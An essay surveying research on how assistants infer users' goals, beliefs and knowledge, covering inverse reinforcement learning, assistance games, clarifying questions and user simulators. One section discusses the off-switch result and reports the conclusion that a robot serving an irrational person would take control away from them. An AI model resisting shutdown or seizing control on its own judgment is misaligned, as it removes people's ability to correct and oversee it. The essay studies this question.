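People routinely judge what others want and when they have made a mistake, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity, and they suggest building a small set of these into the helper. Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the reversed commuter. But it would not determine how strong a preference is, and it would be wrong about someone who wants to go to the dentist but always puts it off.

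Looking inside a person's head would help us infer their goals only if we made further assumptions. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls a bet from Bob, who is playing very confidently. Her call is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want to win Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. We could tell which goal she has if we could see whether her reasoning used the cards or Bob's manner. But we would first have to establish which part of her brain represents the cards, and labeling a part that way on a diagram can be misleading, just as calling a model parameter a "forgetting rate" can be.

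Choices that involve a known value can settle more. Suppose the bus company takes $1 off the fare, and that the commuter values a dollar at a dollar. The three explanations no longer agree:

| Explanation | Share of train mornings, usual fare | Share with $1 off the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Train worth $1 more, rationality 1 | 73% | 50% |
| Train worth $2 more, rationality 0.5 | 73% | 62% |
| Bus worth $1 more, rationality −1 | 73% | 88% |

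With about 70 mornings at the lower fare, the difference between the first two rows would be twice its standard error. Like Liu and Culpepper's repeated questions, this works because some things stay fixed while another changes. Here, the value of money and the person's rationality have to stay fixed while the fare changes. If the commuter thinks carefully about fares but takes the train out of habit, one rationality parameter can't describe both, and the estimate will be wrong.

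Researchers sometimes fix a value only for convenience. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a normalisation constraint, a rule that selects one of the many reward functions that fit the same choices, so that there is a single one to estimate. A helper should treat that function as the person's real reward function only if there is some reason to think the rule is true of that person. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers who already know the rewards, such as 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing, can instead use a player's choices to estimate what the player believes.

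The helper could also ask. Language-model assistants can do this in conversation, but an answer is also behaviour, so interpreting it requires an observation model. Suppose the commuter answers "Would you pay $0.40 to be sure of the train?" as erratically as they choose how to travel. They would say yes 47% of the time if the train is worth $1 more and 52% if it is worth $2 more, so the assistant would learn almost nothing from one answer. Asking helps when people answer more carefully than they act. They may often do so, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change how people describe their values.

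### Which errors a helper can tolerate

Only some ambiguities in the inferred rewards matter to a helper, and Skalse and Abate proved which ones do for each of the common observation models. Suppose people choose according to the Boltzmann formula, the data are unlimited, and the helper uses the inferred rewards in the environment where it learned them. Every reward function that fits the data then ranks all possible ways of behaving in the same order as the true one. Assuming the wrong rationality parameter doesn't change the order, because it only multiplies all the rewards by the same positive number.

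In the commuter example, the wrong rationality parameter led to the wrong decision because the assistant compared the value of the train, which it had inferred from choices, with a fee it knew in dollars. If it had also inferred how much the commuter dislikes fees from the same choices, a mistake about rationality would have doubled or halved both numbers, and the decision would have stayed the same. A wrong scale can lead to wrong decisions when the helper compares inferred rewards with something measured separately, such as its own running costs or another person's interests.

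How much error a helper can tolerate also depends on what it needs to know:

| Assumed model of the person | To find the best course of action | To rank every course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | The person must take every action sometimes and the best one most often | Only the rationality parameter may be wrong |
| Always chooses the best option | No error is tolerable | Impossible in almost all cases, even if the model is correct |

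The Boltzmann formula can therefore be quite inaccurate and still lead to the best action, as long as people choose the best option more often than any other. Systematic biases violate this condition. The model of perfect choice has a different weakness, because someone who always takes the best option never reveals how they rank the others. If the train is cancelled, the assistant may not know whether to suggest the bus or a taxi.

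Guarantees no longer hold when the environment changes. Suppose a driver's choices show that a shortcut is worth 5 to her on average, and the shortcut is clear half the time. Different reward functions could give that average. For example, the shortcut might be worth 10 when clear and 0 when blocked, or 1,000 when clear and −990 when blocked. If the chance of a clear road rises to 51%, the shortcut is worth an average of 5.1 under the first reward function and 24.9 under the second.

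Mistakes about patience can have the same effect. Suppose the driver values tomorrow's rewards at 90% of today's. A bonus of 900 for doing something today and a charge of 1,000 for it tomorrow would cancel exactly, so adding them would not change her behaviour. A helper that used 89% instead would value the charge at only 890 and overvalue the action by 10. Larger bonuses and charges could make the error arbitrarily large.

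Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen with any difference, however small, in the discount rate or in how the environment works, unless people's actions don't affect what happens next. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two are almost unrelated. If the helper's assumptions are even slightly wrong in one of these ways, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one. If the helper learned the rewards correctly in one environment and uses them in another, the distance can be as high as 1.

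These are worst cases. Few people would believe that a blocked shortcut is worth −990, and a helper that started by assuming moderate rewards would probably choose a more sensible explanation. Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny error in the observed behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred rewards, but their proof depends on people who are almost indifferent between their options. They cite experiments in which wrong models of people led to large errors and better models led to smaller ones. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that economists have found some predictions about new circumstances that hold for every reward function that fits the observed behaviour. So a helper may still be able to act safely in a new environment, but it has to check that the prediction it needs is one of these.

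### Treating the person as a partner

Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that the person being watched acts as though no helper were there. An assistance game includes the helper in the model. The person and the helper share one reward function, but only the person knows it at the start. At each step, the person acts, and the helper uses that action to revise its estimate of the goal before acting itself. Since the person benefits if the helper understands them, they may choose an action partly for the information it gives the helper. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced this model in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

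*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises one of the best-known results on assistance games. If a robot is uncertain about a person's goals and treats their decision to switch it off as evidence about those goals, it can have a reason not to interfere with the off switch.

The value of letting a person decide depends on how often they judge correctly. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of benefiting the person by 1 unit and a 40% chance of harming them by 1 unit. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. If the robot defers to the person and they always judge correctly, the plan goes ahead only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6. If they judge correctly 73% of the time, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.73 − 0.4 × 0.27, or about 0.33, which is still better than acting at once. But if they are right only half the time, deferring is worth 0.1, and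 the robot does better by acting at once.

In this example, the robot should defer rather than act alone only if the person's chance of judging correctly is higher than the robot's confidence in the plan. The robot's reason to leave the off switch alone therefore depends on how rational it thinks the person is, which the person's choices may not reveal. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person.

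### Reading an action as a signal

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show why it can matter whether a robot expects the person to send signals. In their example, a person and a robot building a shape have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. Shape X needs both new blocks at the side, while shape Y needs one at the side and one on top. Only the person knows which shape they want.

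Suppose the robot starts with a 20% probability that the person wants X and an 80% probability that they want Y. If it uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, it assumes the person acts as they would alone. Someone building X has to put their block at the side, while someone building Y could start with either position and so would choose the side half the time. After the robot sees a block at the side, its probability for X is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. Y is still more likely, so the robot adds a block on top and completes Y. If the person puts their block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side and again completes Y, so the person can't get X, however rational they are.

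If the robot expects the person to signal their goal, it reasons one step further. A person who wanted Y would do better to put the block on top, which would remove all doubt, so only someone who wants X has a reason to put it at the side. The robot therefore treats a block at the side as a sure sign of X, and the person can get either shape, whatever the robot believed at first.

Finding the best strategy in an assistance game normally takes far too much computing. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning is enough when each goal has its own signalling actions and the person loses nothing by signalling. Their method takes about as much computing as planning with a known goal. They tested it on the block-building example.

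The result also assumes that the person knows what the robot believes, works out how a simpler robot would respond, and acts on this with almost perfect rationality. The right signal can be only barely better than the alternatives. If the simpler robot almost never makes a mistake and starts out doubting X, the rationality the person needs grows exponentially.

Suppose instead that people build as they would alone, without signaling. With the same starting probabilities, the ordinary robot always completes Y and is wrong for the 20% who want X. The robot that expects signals is always right for people who want X, but it is wrong whenever someone who wants Y starts at the side, which is 40% of all cases, and it is certain that it is right. A helper built on a better theory of how people could cooperate can therefore do worse if people don't cooperate that way.

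Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge this objection and reply that their robot responds more to what the person does, which gives the person more control over the result even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate. This is a good argument when people use the robot repeatedly, since they can learn that the side means X. With the ordinary robot, they couldn't get shape X however much they practiced.

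### Learning to work together

A person and an assistant may have to develop their signals through experience. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that repeats for many rounds. In each round, the person has a new preference and acts on it. The assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive the same reward.

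The number of combinations of a rule for the person and a rule for the assistant grows very quickly with the number of preferences and actions. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found learning methods that avoid searching through them all. In the long run, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed combination would have earned. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage, under a standard assumption similar to P ≠ NP.

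Over T rounds, the total shortfall from this 63% level grows roughly as T to the power ¾, so halving the average shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two players start with a shared code that links sequences of the person's actions to rules for the assistant, the total grows roughly as the square root of T, and halving the average takes only four times as many rounds.

The guarantee covers the third kind of success, benefit to the person, without requiring an accurate estimate of their goals. But it assumes that the assistant sees the actual reward after every round, whereas a real assistant usually gets at most a rating or a thank-you and would have to infer the benefit from that. It also assumes that the person follows a particular learning algorithm, and that the sequence of preferences, which can change from round to round, is fixed before the game begins. Ananthakrishnan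 and colleagues prove that there are fundamental limits on learning when preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as they would if the assistant's help changed what the person wanted.

### Goals missing from the list

A helper also has to include the person's actual goal among those it considers. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies robot arms that people steer with a joystick. The usual software has a fixed list of goals, such as opening the oven or cleaning a plate, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal after every joystick movement.

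If the person's real goal isn't on the list, the robot can assign a high probability to a wrong one, because the probabilities of the listed goals always add up to 1. Suppose someone wants to water a plant near the plate, and each movement towards the plant is twice as likely for a person who wants the plate as for one who wants the oven. If the plate and the oven start out equally likely, five such movements raise the robot's probability for the plate to 97%, and more movements raise it further.

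Fu and colleagues had a language model suggest new goals as the situation changed. If the person's movements didn't match any of them, the robot arm returned full control to the person. In a study with 12 participants, people spent less time steering the arm and were more satisfied than with other methods. The robot's skills were imperfect, so participants had to correct its fine movements. They could do this while it was moving because its help was blended with their own steering.

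## Language-model assistants that infer what users want, know and believe

The robot arm had to choose among possible goals. But people also act on beliefs, and someone with a false belief can act exactly as if they had a different goal. A person who opens cupboard A may want the crackers inside, or may want tea and wrongly believe it's there. They need the crackers in the first case, but in the second they need to hear that the tea is in cupboard B.

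If an assistant is 70% sure that a person wants crackers, seeing them open cupboard A, where the crackers are, shouldn't change that figure, because someone who wants tea and wrongly believes it's in A would open it too. An assistant that assumes everyone's beliefs are correct can't consider that explanation, so it will become certain that the person wants crackers.

Psychologists study this kind of inference with false-belief stories, in which an object moves while one character is out of the room. *UserHarness* (2026) treats where the character searches as the result of both a goal and a belief. What the character has seen is evidence of what they believe. Suppose a character searches A after someone has moved the tea from A to B. If they left the kitchen before the move, they probably still believe the tea is in A, but if they watched it, they probably want something other than the tea.

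Language models can partly infer what a character believes when a story spells out who saw what. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 models that anyone can download. The best got 74.5% of the stories right, compared with about 83% for people. But an assistant often has to infer a user's beliefs without knowing what the user has seen or read.

It's easier to infer a belief when the goal is already known. Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, studied this case with a game on a grid, using no language model. Sixty people placed identical-looking keys on trays to help a player work out which door each key opened. Another 50 people then saw the most common placements and rated how strongly they believed each key opened each door. The paper models players as asking why a helpful designer would have put a key on a particular tray.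 The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.949 with the ratings.

A simple baseline, which assumes that a key probably opens a nearby door, reached 0.906, so the high correlation is weak evidence that players reasoned about the designer. Layouts with two equally close doors are more informative, because the baseline gives each door 50% but people often strongly favoured one, as the fuller model predicted. The players reported their beliefs directly, so Ying and colleagues could check the inferences against those reports instead of relying on behaviour alone.

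### Helping someone who is looking in the wrong place

*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems can act on this kind of inference. A robot in a simulated home watches a character and decides at each step whether to help. In some episodes the character has a false belief about, for example, where an object is. In others the character has an unstated goal, which the robot must infer from behaviour such as searching or repeatedly failing to do something.

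In one episode, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot should do nothing while his mistake makes no difference to him, but should fetch the apple from the fridge once he has looked for it and failed to find it. *MindPower* (2025), the earlier test on which MindHelper builds, includes cases where the robot can't see where an object went and should tell the person that it has moved.

Zhang and colleagues compared existing models with their own system, MindClaw.

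| System | Acted in time when help was needed | Stayed silent when it wasn't | Average of the two | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 99.5% | 55.1% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.1% | 94.3% | 53.2% | 0% |
| OneThinker | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 0% |
| MindClaw | 35.7% | 99.9% | 67.8% | 14.4% |

A robot that did nothing would get an average score of 50%. OneThinker, a video-reasoning model, got exactly this score by staying silent in every episode. Zhang and colleagues noticed the problem because they also measured how often each model did nothing.

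MindClaw keeps a list of where objects are and another of where each person believes they are. A separate component decides whether to update the lists, reason about the person, act or do nothing. When Zhang and colleagues removed the lists, the system completed no tasks, although its average score for timing fell only to 61.4%. Even if it scored 100% for silence, that average means it still acted in time in at least 23% of the episodes that needed help.

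Removing the lists also disrupted the rest of the system, which then failed to start an action in 76% of the cases that required one. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the value of representing beliefs. Even the full system failed to act in time in nearly two thirds of the episodes where the character needed help.

The published results combine false beliefs with unstated goals, so we can't tell from them how often a system mistakes one for the other. A better test would use pairs of episodes in which the character behaves identically but has seen different things. In one, David watches someone move the tea and then opens cupboard A. In the other, he opens the same cupboard but was out of the room when the tea was moved. A robot that ignores what he has seen would respond the same way both times, and could be right in at most one of them.

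### When a question is worth asking

An assistant that can talk could ask David what he wants, but questions take up people's time, and some answers wouldn't change what the assistant does. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proposes REVOIR, a method for deciding when to ask that treats the conversation as an assistance game.

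One of their examples is a user who asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. The user might mean the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. In REVOIR, a language model lists five things the user could mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores, scaled to add up to 1, serve as probabilities. The model then simulates how a user with each meaning in mind would reply to a question, and estimates how good its answer would be after that reply. REVOIR asks the question if

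expected quality after asking − cost of the question and reply > expected value of answering now

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the user means the 1947 film and a 40% chance that they mean the remake. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and asking a question first subtracts 0.1. Answering "Edmund Gwenn" straight away has an expected score of 0.6, and asking which film they mean has an expected score of 0.9, so the assistant should ask. If it were 95% sure that the user meant the 1947 film, it should answer without asking.

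The calculation changes if the user can correct a wrong answer. If a correction also lowers the payoff by 0.1, answering immediately is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.96, which is better than asking. But this assumes the user always notices the mistake. If they notice only half the time, answering immediately is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.78, and the assistant should ask. REVOIR makes the more optimistic assumption, setting the chance of a correction equal to the chance that the most probable interpretation is wrong.

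Other methods choose the question that most reduces uncertainty about what the user wants. This can waste the user's time. If the black tea and the green tea are in the same tin, a robot that asks David which one he wants would learn more about him but should still fetch the same tin.

### What REVOIR gained

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions from the CondAmbigQA data set. The language model GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and scored each answer from 0 to 1. These results are for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, when its first answer was final.

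| Method | Questions asked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.495 |
| Model trained to ask questions | 3.3 | 0.451 |
| Ask to reduce uncertainty, small word budget | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| REVOIR, small word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| Reason in writing, then ask or answer | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| REVOIR, large word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Same written reasoning, best of 20 attempts | 5.6 | 0.564 |
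| Model given the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 |

With a small budget, REVOIR did about as well as ordinary written reasoning while asking half as many questions. With a large budget, it closed a little under half the gap between answering immediately and being given the correct answer. Choosing the best of 20 attempts scored slightly higher but used more than three times as much text.

When the user could correct its answers, REVOIR with the large budget asked 2.6 questions instead of 5.6 and received 1.3 corrections. With the small budget, its total of questions and corrections rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2. The assistant using ordinary written reasoning asked more questions when the user could correct it than when the user could not.

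In a second test, an assistant had to cook in a simulated kitchen for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave REVOIR examples of other users' preferences, and it then satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 49.5%. REVOIR asked all its questions before starting to cook, so it couldn't ask about anything that came up while it was cooking.

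Given a little time to reason, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite beat every interactive method by answering immediately and covering several possible meanings at once. For the Santa question, it named five actors from different versions of the story. The scoring rules didn't penalise extra length, so a long answer that covered every meaning could do well without any inference about the user. Sometimes a list is what the user needs, but an assistant booking a flight has to work out which one the user wants.

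More reasoning didn't make the other models better at deciding when to ask. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at any reasoning level above low. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to check whether it had understood the request.

### Predicting what real people believe

Both systems interacted with simulated people, but for *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) collected beliefs from 54 real people. The participants filled in questionnaires about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning, and a chatbot interviewed them about their reasons. In one task, language models read part of an interview and predicted whether the person thought some factor, such as more reliable technology, would raise or lower support for a policy. In another, they predicted the person's opinion after a change, such as keeping camera footage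 for only two days.

| Prediction | Effect of a factor | Opinion after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 66% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 63% |
| Best system tested | 78% | 69% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 85% | 86% |

The last row shows how consistently people repeated their own answers, which is a reasonable target for a model, although it comes from only 13 participants. The best system improved on the baseline of always giving the most common answer by 12 of the 19 points available on the first task and 10 of 27 on the second. Newer models may do better. Some models only matched the baseline on the second task, at about 58%, but were much better than it at predicting whether an opinion would rise or fall.

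The models were weakest at recognising whether an opinion had changed at all. On healthcare, GPT-4o got this right 49% of the time, compared with 80% for participants repeating their own answers. When it recognised a change, it usually got the direction right. An assistant with this weakness could keep relying on an early impression of a user who has since changed their mind.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the predictions depended on the individual. GPT-4o correctly predicted 40% of the changed opinions when given only demographic information, 63% when given the person's own interview, and 39% when given someone else's interview on the same topic. The model therefore used information about the individual, not just about the topic.

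That information didn't carry over to other topics. GPT-4o was only 45% accurate when it used the person's interview on one topic to predict their changed opinions on another. Li and colleagues conclude that the models match related statements instead of building a consistent picture of the person. That may be right, but it may also be hard to predict someone's views on zoning from their views on cameras. It would help to know how well another person could make the same predictions from the same interviews.

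### Reading a model's internal picture of its user

Researchers can also look for an estimate of the user inside the model. A language model turns a conversation into a large set of numbers, and some of them affect how it treats the person. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, extracted this information from three models:

1. They gave the model a conversation and asked it multiple-choice questions about the user, such as their education or continent.
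2. They trained a small add-on to compress the model's internal state after the conversation into 128 numbers.
3. They inserted those numbers into a second copy of the model, which hadn't seen the conversation, and adjusted the add-on until the two copies gave similar answers about the user.

In Llama-3.1-8B, editing the 128 numbers produced the intended change in the model's answers 78% of the time, compared with 21% for similar edits to the full internal state and 13% for random edits. In one example, lowering the inferred income led the model to suggest cheaper travel. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the numbers affect the model's behaviour. However, the edits weren't very precise, and also changed an average of 37% of the answers about other characteristics.

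Holmov and colleagues validated their method against the model's own answers because they wanted to know what the model infers about the user. Helping the user also requires those inferences to be correct. A model that consistently overestimated its users' education could pass all these tests and still give them explanations they couldn't follow.

In an earlier approach, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict users' characteristics from a model's internal state. They often create the training conversations by inserting obvious clues about the user. When Holmov and colleagues trained probes this way on Llama-3.1-8B, the probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar conversations but only 0.43 on natural ones.

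Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing every probe's score with how well simple features of the text predict the same thing. Garg applied this kind of check to four well-known probing studies, including one that claimed models represent their users' demographics. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text alone largely explained others. A high probe score is therefore weak evidence that a model has inferred anything about its user, unless researchers also report how well the text alone predicts the same characteristic.

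### When a language model plays the user

Tests of whole assistants can also reveal the answer to the assistant. In the CondAmbigQA test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to simulate the user, giving it the true meaning of each question and telling it to answer the assistant's questions accordingly. The test therefore measures how well an assistant recovers a meaning written in the simulator's instructions when the simulator's replies are truthful and relevant. If a reply repeats those instructions too closely, the assistant can copy the meaning from it, much as some neural knowledge-tracing models could copy answers that had leaked into their data.

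As a precaution, REVOIR predicted users' replies with different instructions from the simulator's, and usually with a different model. The researchers also simulated an inattentive user who, one time in five, dismissed the question with a reply such as "I don't remember exactly." REVOIR still had the highest score when its first answer was final. This tests uninformative replies, but people also give misleading ones, as when someone who is mistaken about which tax form they need confidently names the wrong form.

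Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also checked the simulator against people. Nine annotators read recorded conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them if they had asked the question. Their verdicts agreed with the simulator's on 72 of 89 conversations. But they were satisfied with 74 of the 89 answers, so a simulator that accepted every answer would have agreed with them slightly more often.

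People rejected only 8 of the 18 answers that the simulator had rejected. According to Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, six of the disputed answers looked satisfactory but conflicted with the meaning the annotators had been given. The people may have missed the mistakes. If real users miss them too, they won't make the corrections that REVOIR relies on, and the assistant should ask more questions before answering.

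In a much larger comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, and ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The customer-service agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones.

The simulators were too helpful, tending to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, while people gave less information at first. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. People also complained more directly when something went wrong. Telling a simulator to behave more like a person made some of its habits more realistic but lowered its overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

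Checking a simulator against the average person can also hide errors for particular groups. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulators were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. An agent's success rate also varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model simulated the user.

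Existing checks for faulty user simulators can miss serious faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a simulator altered to give one agent more favourable feedback. The alteration changed the agents' scores and rankings, but none of four sets of checks detected it.

### Controls for an assistant's inferences

The controls that exposed the false forgetting rate can be adapted to conversations. Researchers could shuffle a user's earlier messages, keeping each question with its reply, and see whether the assistant's estimate of the user's hidden state changes. Whether it should change depends on whether that state changed during the conversation. If a student misunderstood fractions at the start of a lesson and understood them by the end, shuffling should make it harder to estimate what they know now. If a user wanted the 1947 film throughout, the order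 should hardly matter, and a large change in the estimate would be a fault.

Li and colleagues tried a version of this by moving the first seven exchanges of each interview to the end. Predictions got much worse when the model received only a short part of the interview. That may be because the most useful exchanges were no longer in the part it received, so the result doesn't show that the model was following changes in people's beliefs. Replacing the later exchanges with unrelated talk about the weather did not make predictions worse. Their test with someone else's interview is a better control for a stable goal or belief, because it changes the person but keeps the topic.

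A baseline should use an easy strategy that needs no inference about the individual. For MindHelper, this means never acting. For CondAmbigQA, it means listing the most common meanings of the question, with a penalty for length. For a probe, it means predicting the user's characteristics from simple features of the text, such as word counts. An assistant that can't beat the relevant baseline may still be useful, but its score isn't evidence that it has understood the user.

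Researchers could get an independent measure by asking people to bring their own problems and privately write down what they want before the conversation starts. A short quiz could record what they already know. Afterwards, researchers would compare these records with the assistant's estimates and check whether each person had solved their problem. Zhou and colleagues gave participants their goals as written instructions, so even their study didn't test whether an agent could help people with their own goals, which are often vaguer.

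A study should also measure success with both an automatic score and people's judgments, because the two can disagree. In the airline and shopping tasks, the automatic score checks whether the customer database ends up in the expected state. People judged 71% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of this disagreement may come from customers who couldn't see what had happened in the database, but the rest suggests that the automatic score misses things people care about.

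### What conversation adds

Assistants have advantages over the older tutoring programs. A student who says that 3/4 + 1/2 is 4/6 has probably added the top numbers and then the bottom ones. BKT would record only a wrong answer. A language model can recognise the likely misunderstanding and ask the student to explain their method, which would help distinguish a careless slip from a mistaken rule.

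Conversation also gives students new ways to seem to know something they don't. A student can repeat the tutor's explanation fluently without being able to use it, or get the right answer because the last hint gave most of it away. Researchers should therefore test a language model used for knowledge tracing as they would any other model, by checking whether its estimates predict post-test results better than the student's percentage of right answers or a simple model such as PFA.

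Questions are most useful when the person knows the answer. A user can say which film they meant, and David can say that he wants tea. But if the robot asked David where the tea is, he would only repeat his false belief, so the robot has to combine his goal with its own knowledge of the cupboards. Similarly, a student who has misunderstood fractions is a poor judge of their own understanding, so a tutor learns more by setting a problem than by asking "Do you understand?"

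Corrections are also limited, because users can correct only the mistakes they notice. People can usually tell when an assistant has booked the wrong flight, at least if it shows them the details. They are less likely to notice that it has explained the wrong tax rule, because they asked for help with the rule. An assistant can rely on corrections when mistakes are easy to see and easy to reverse. Otherwise, it should ask first or state its assumption so that the user has something specific to check.
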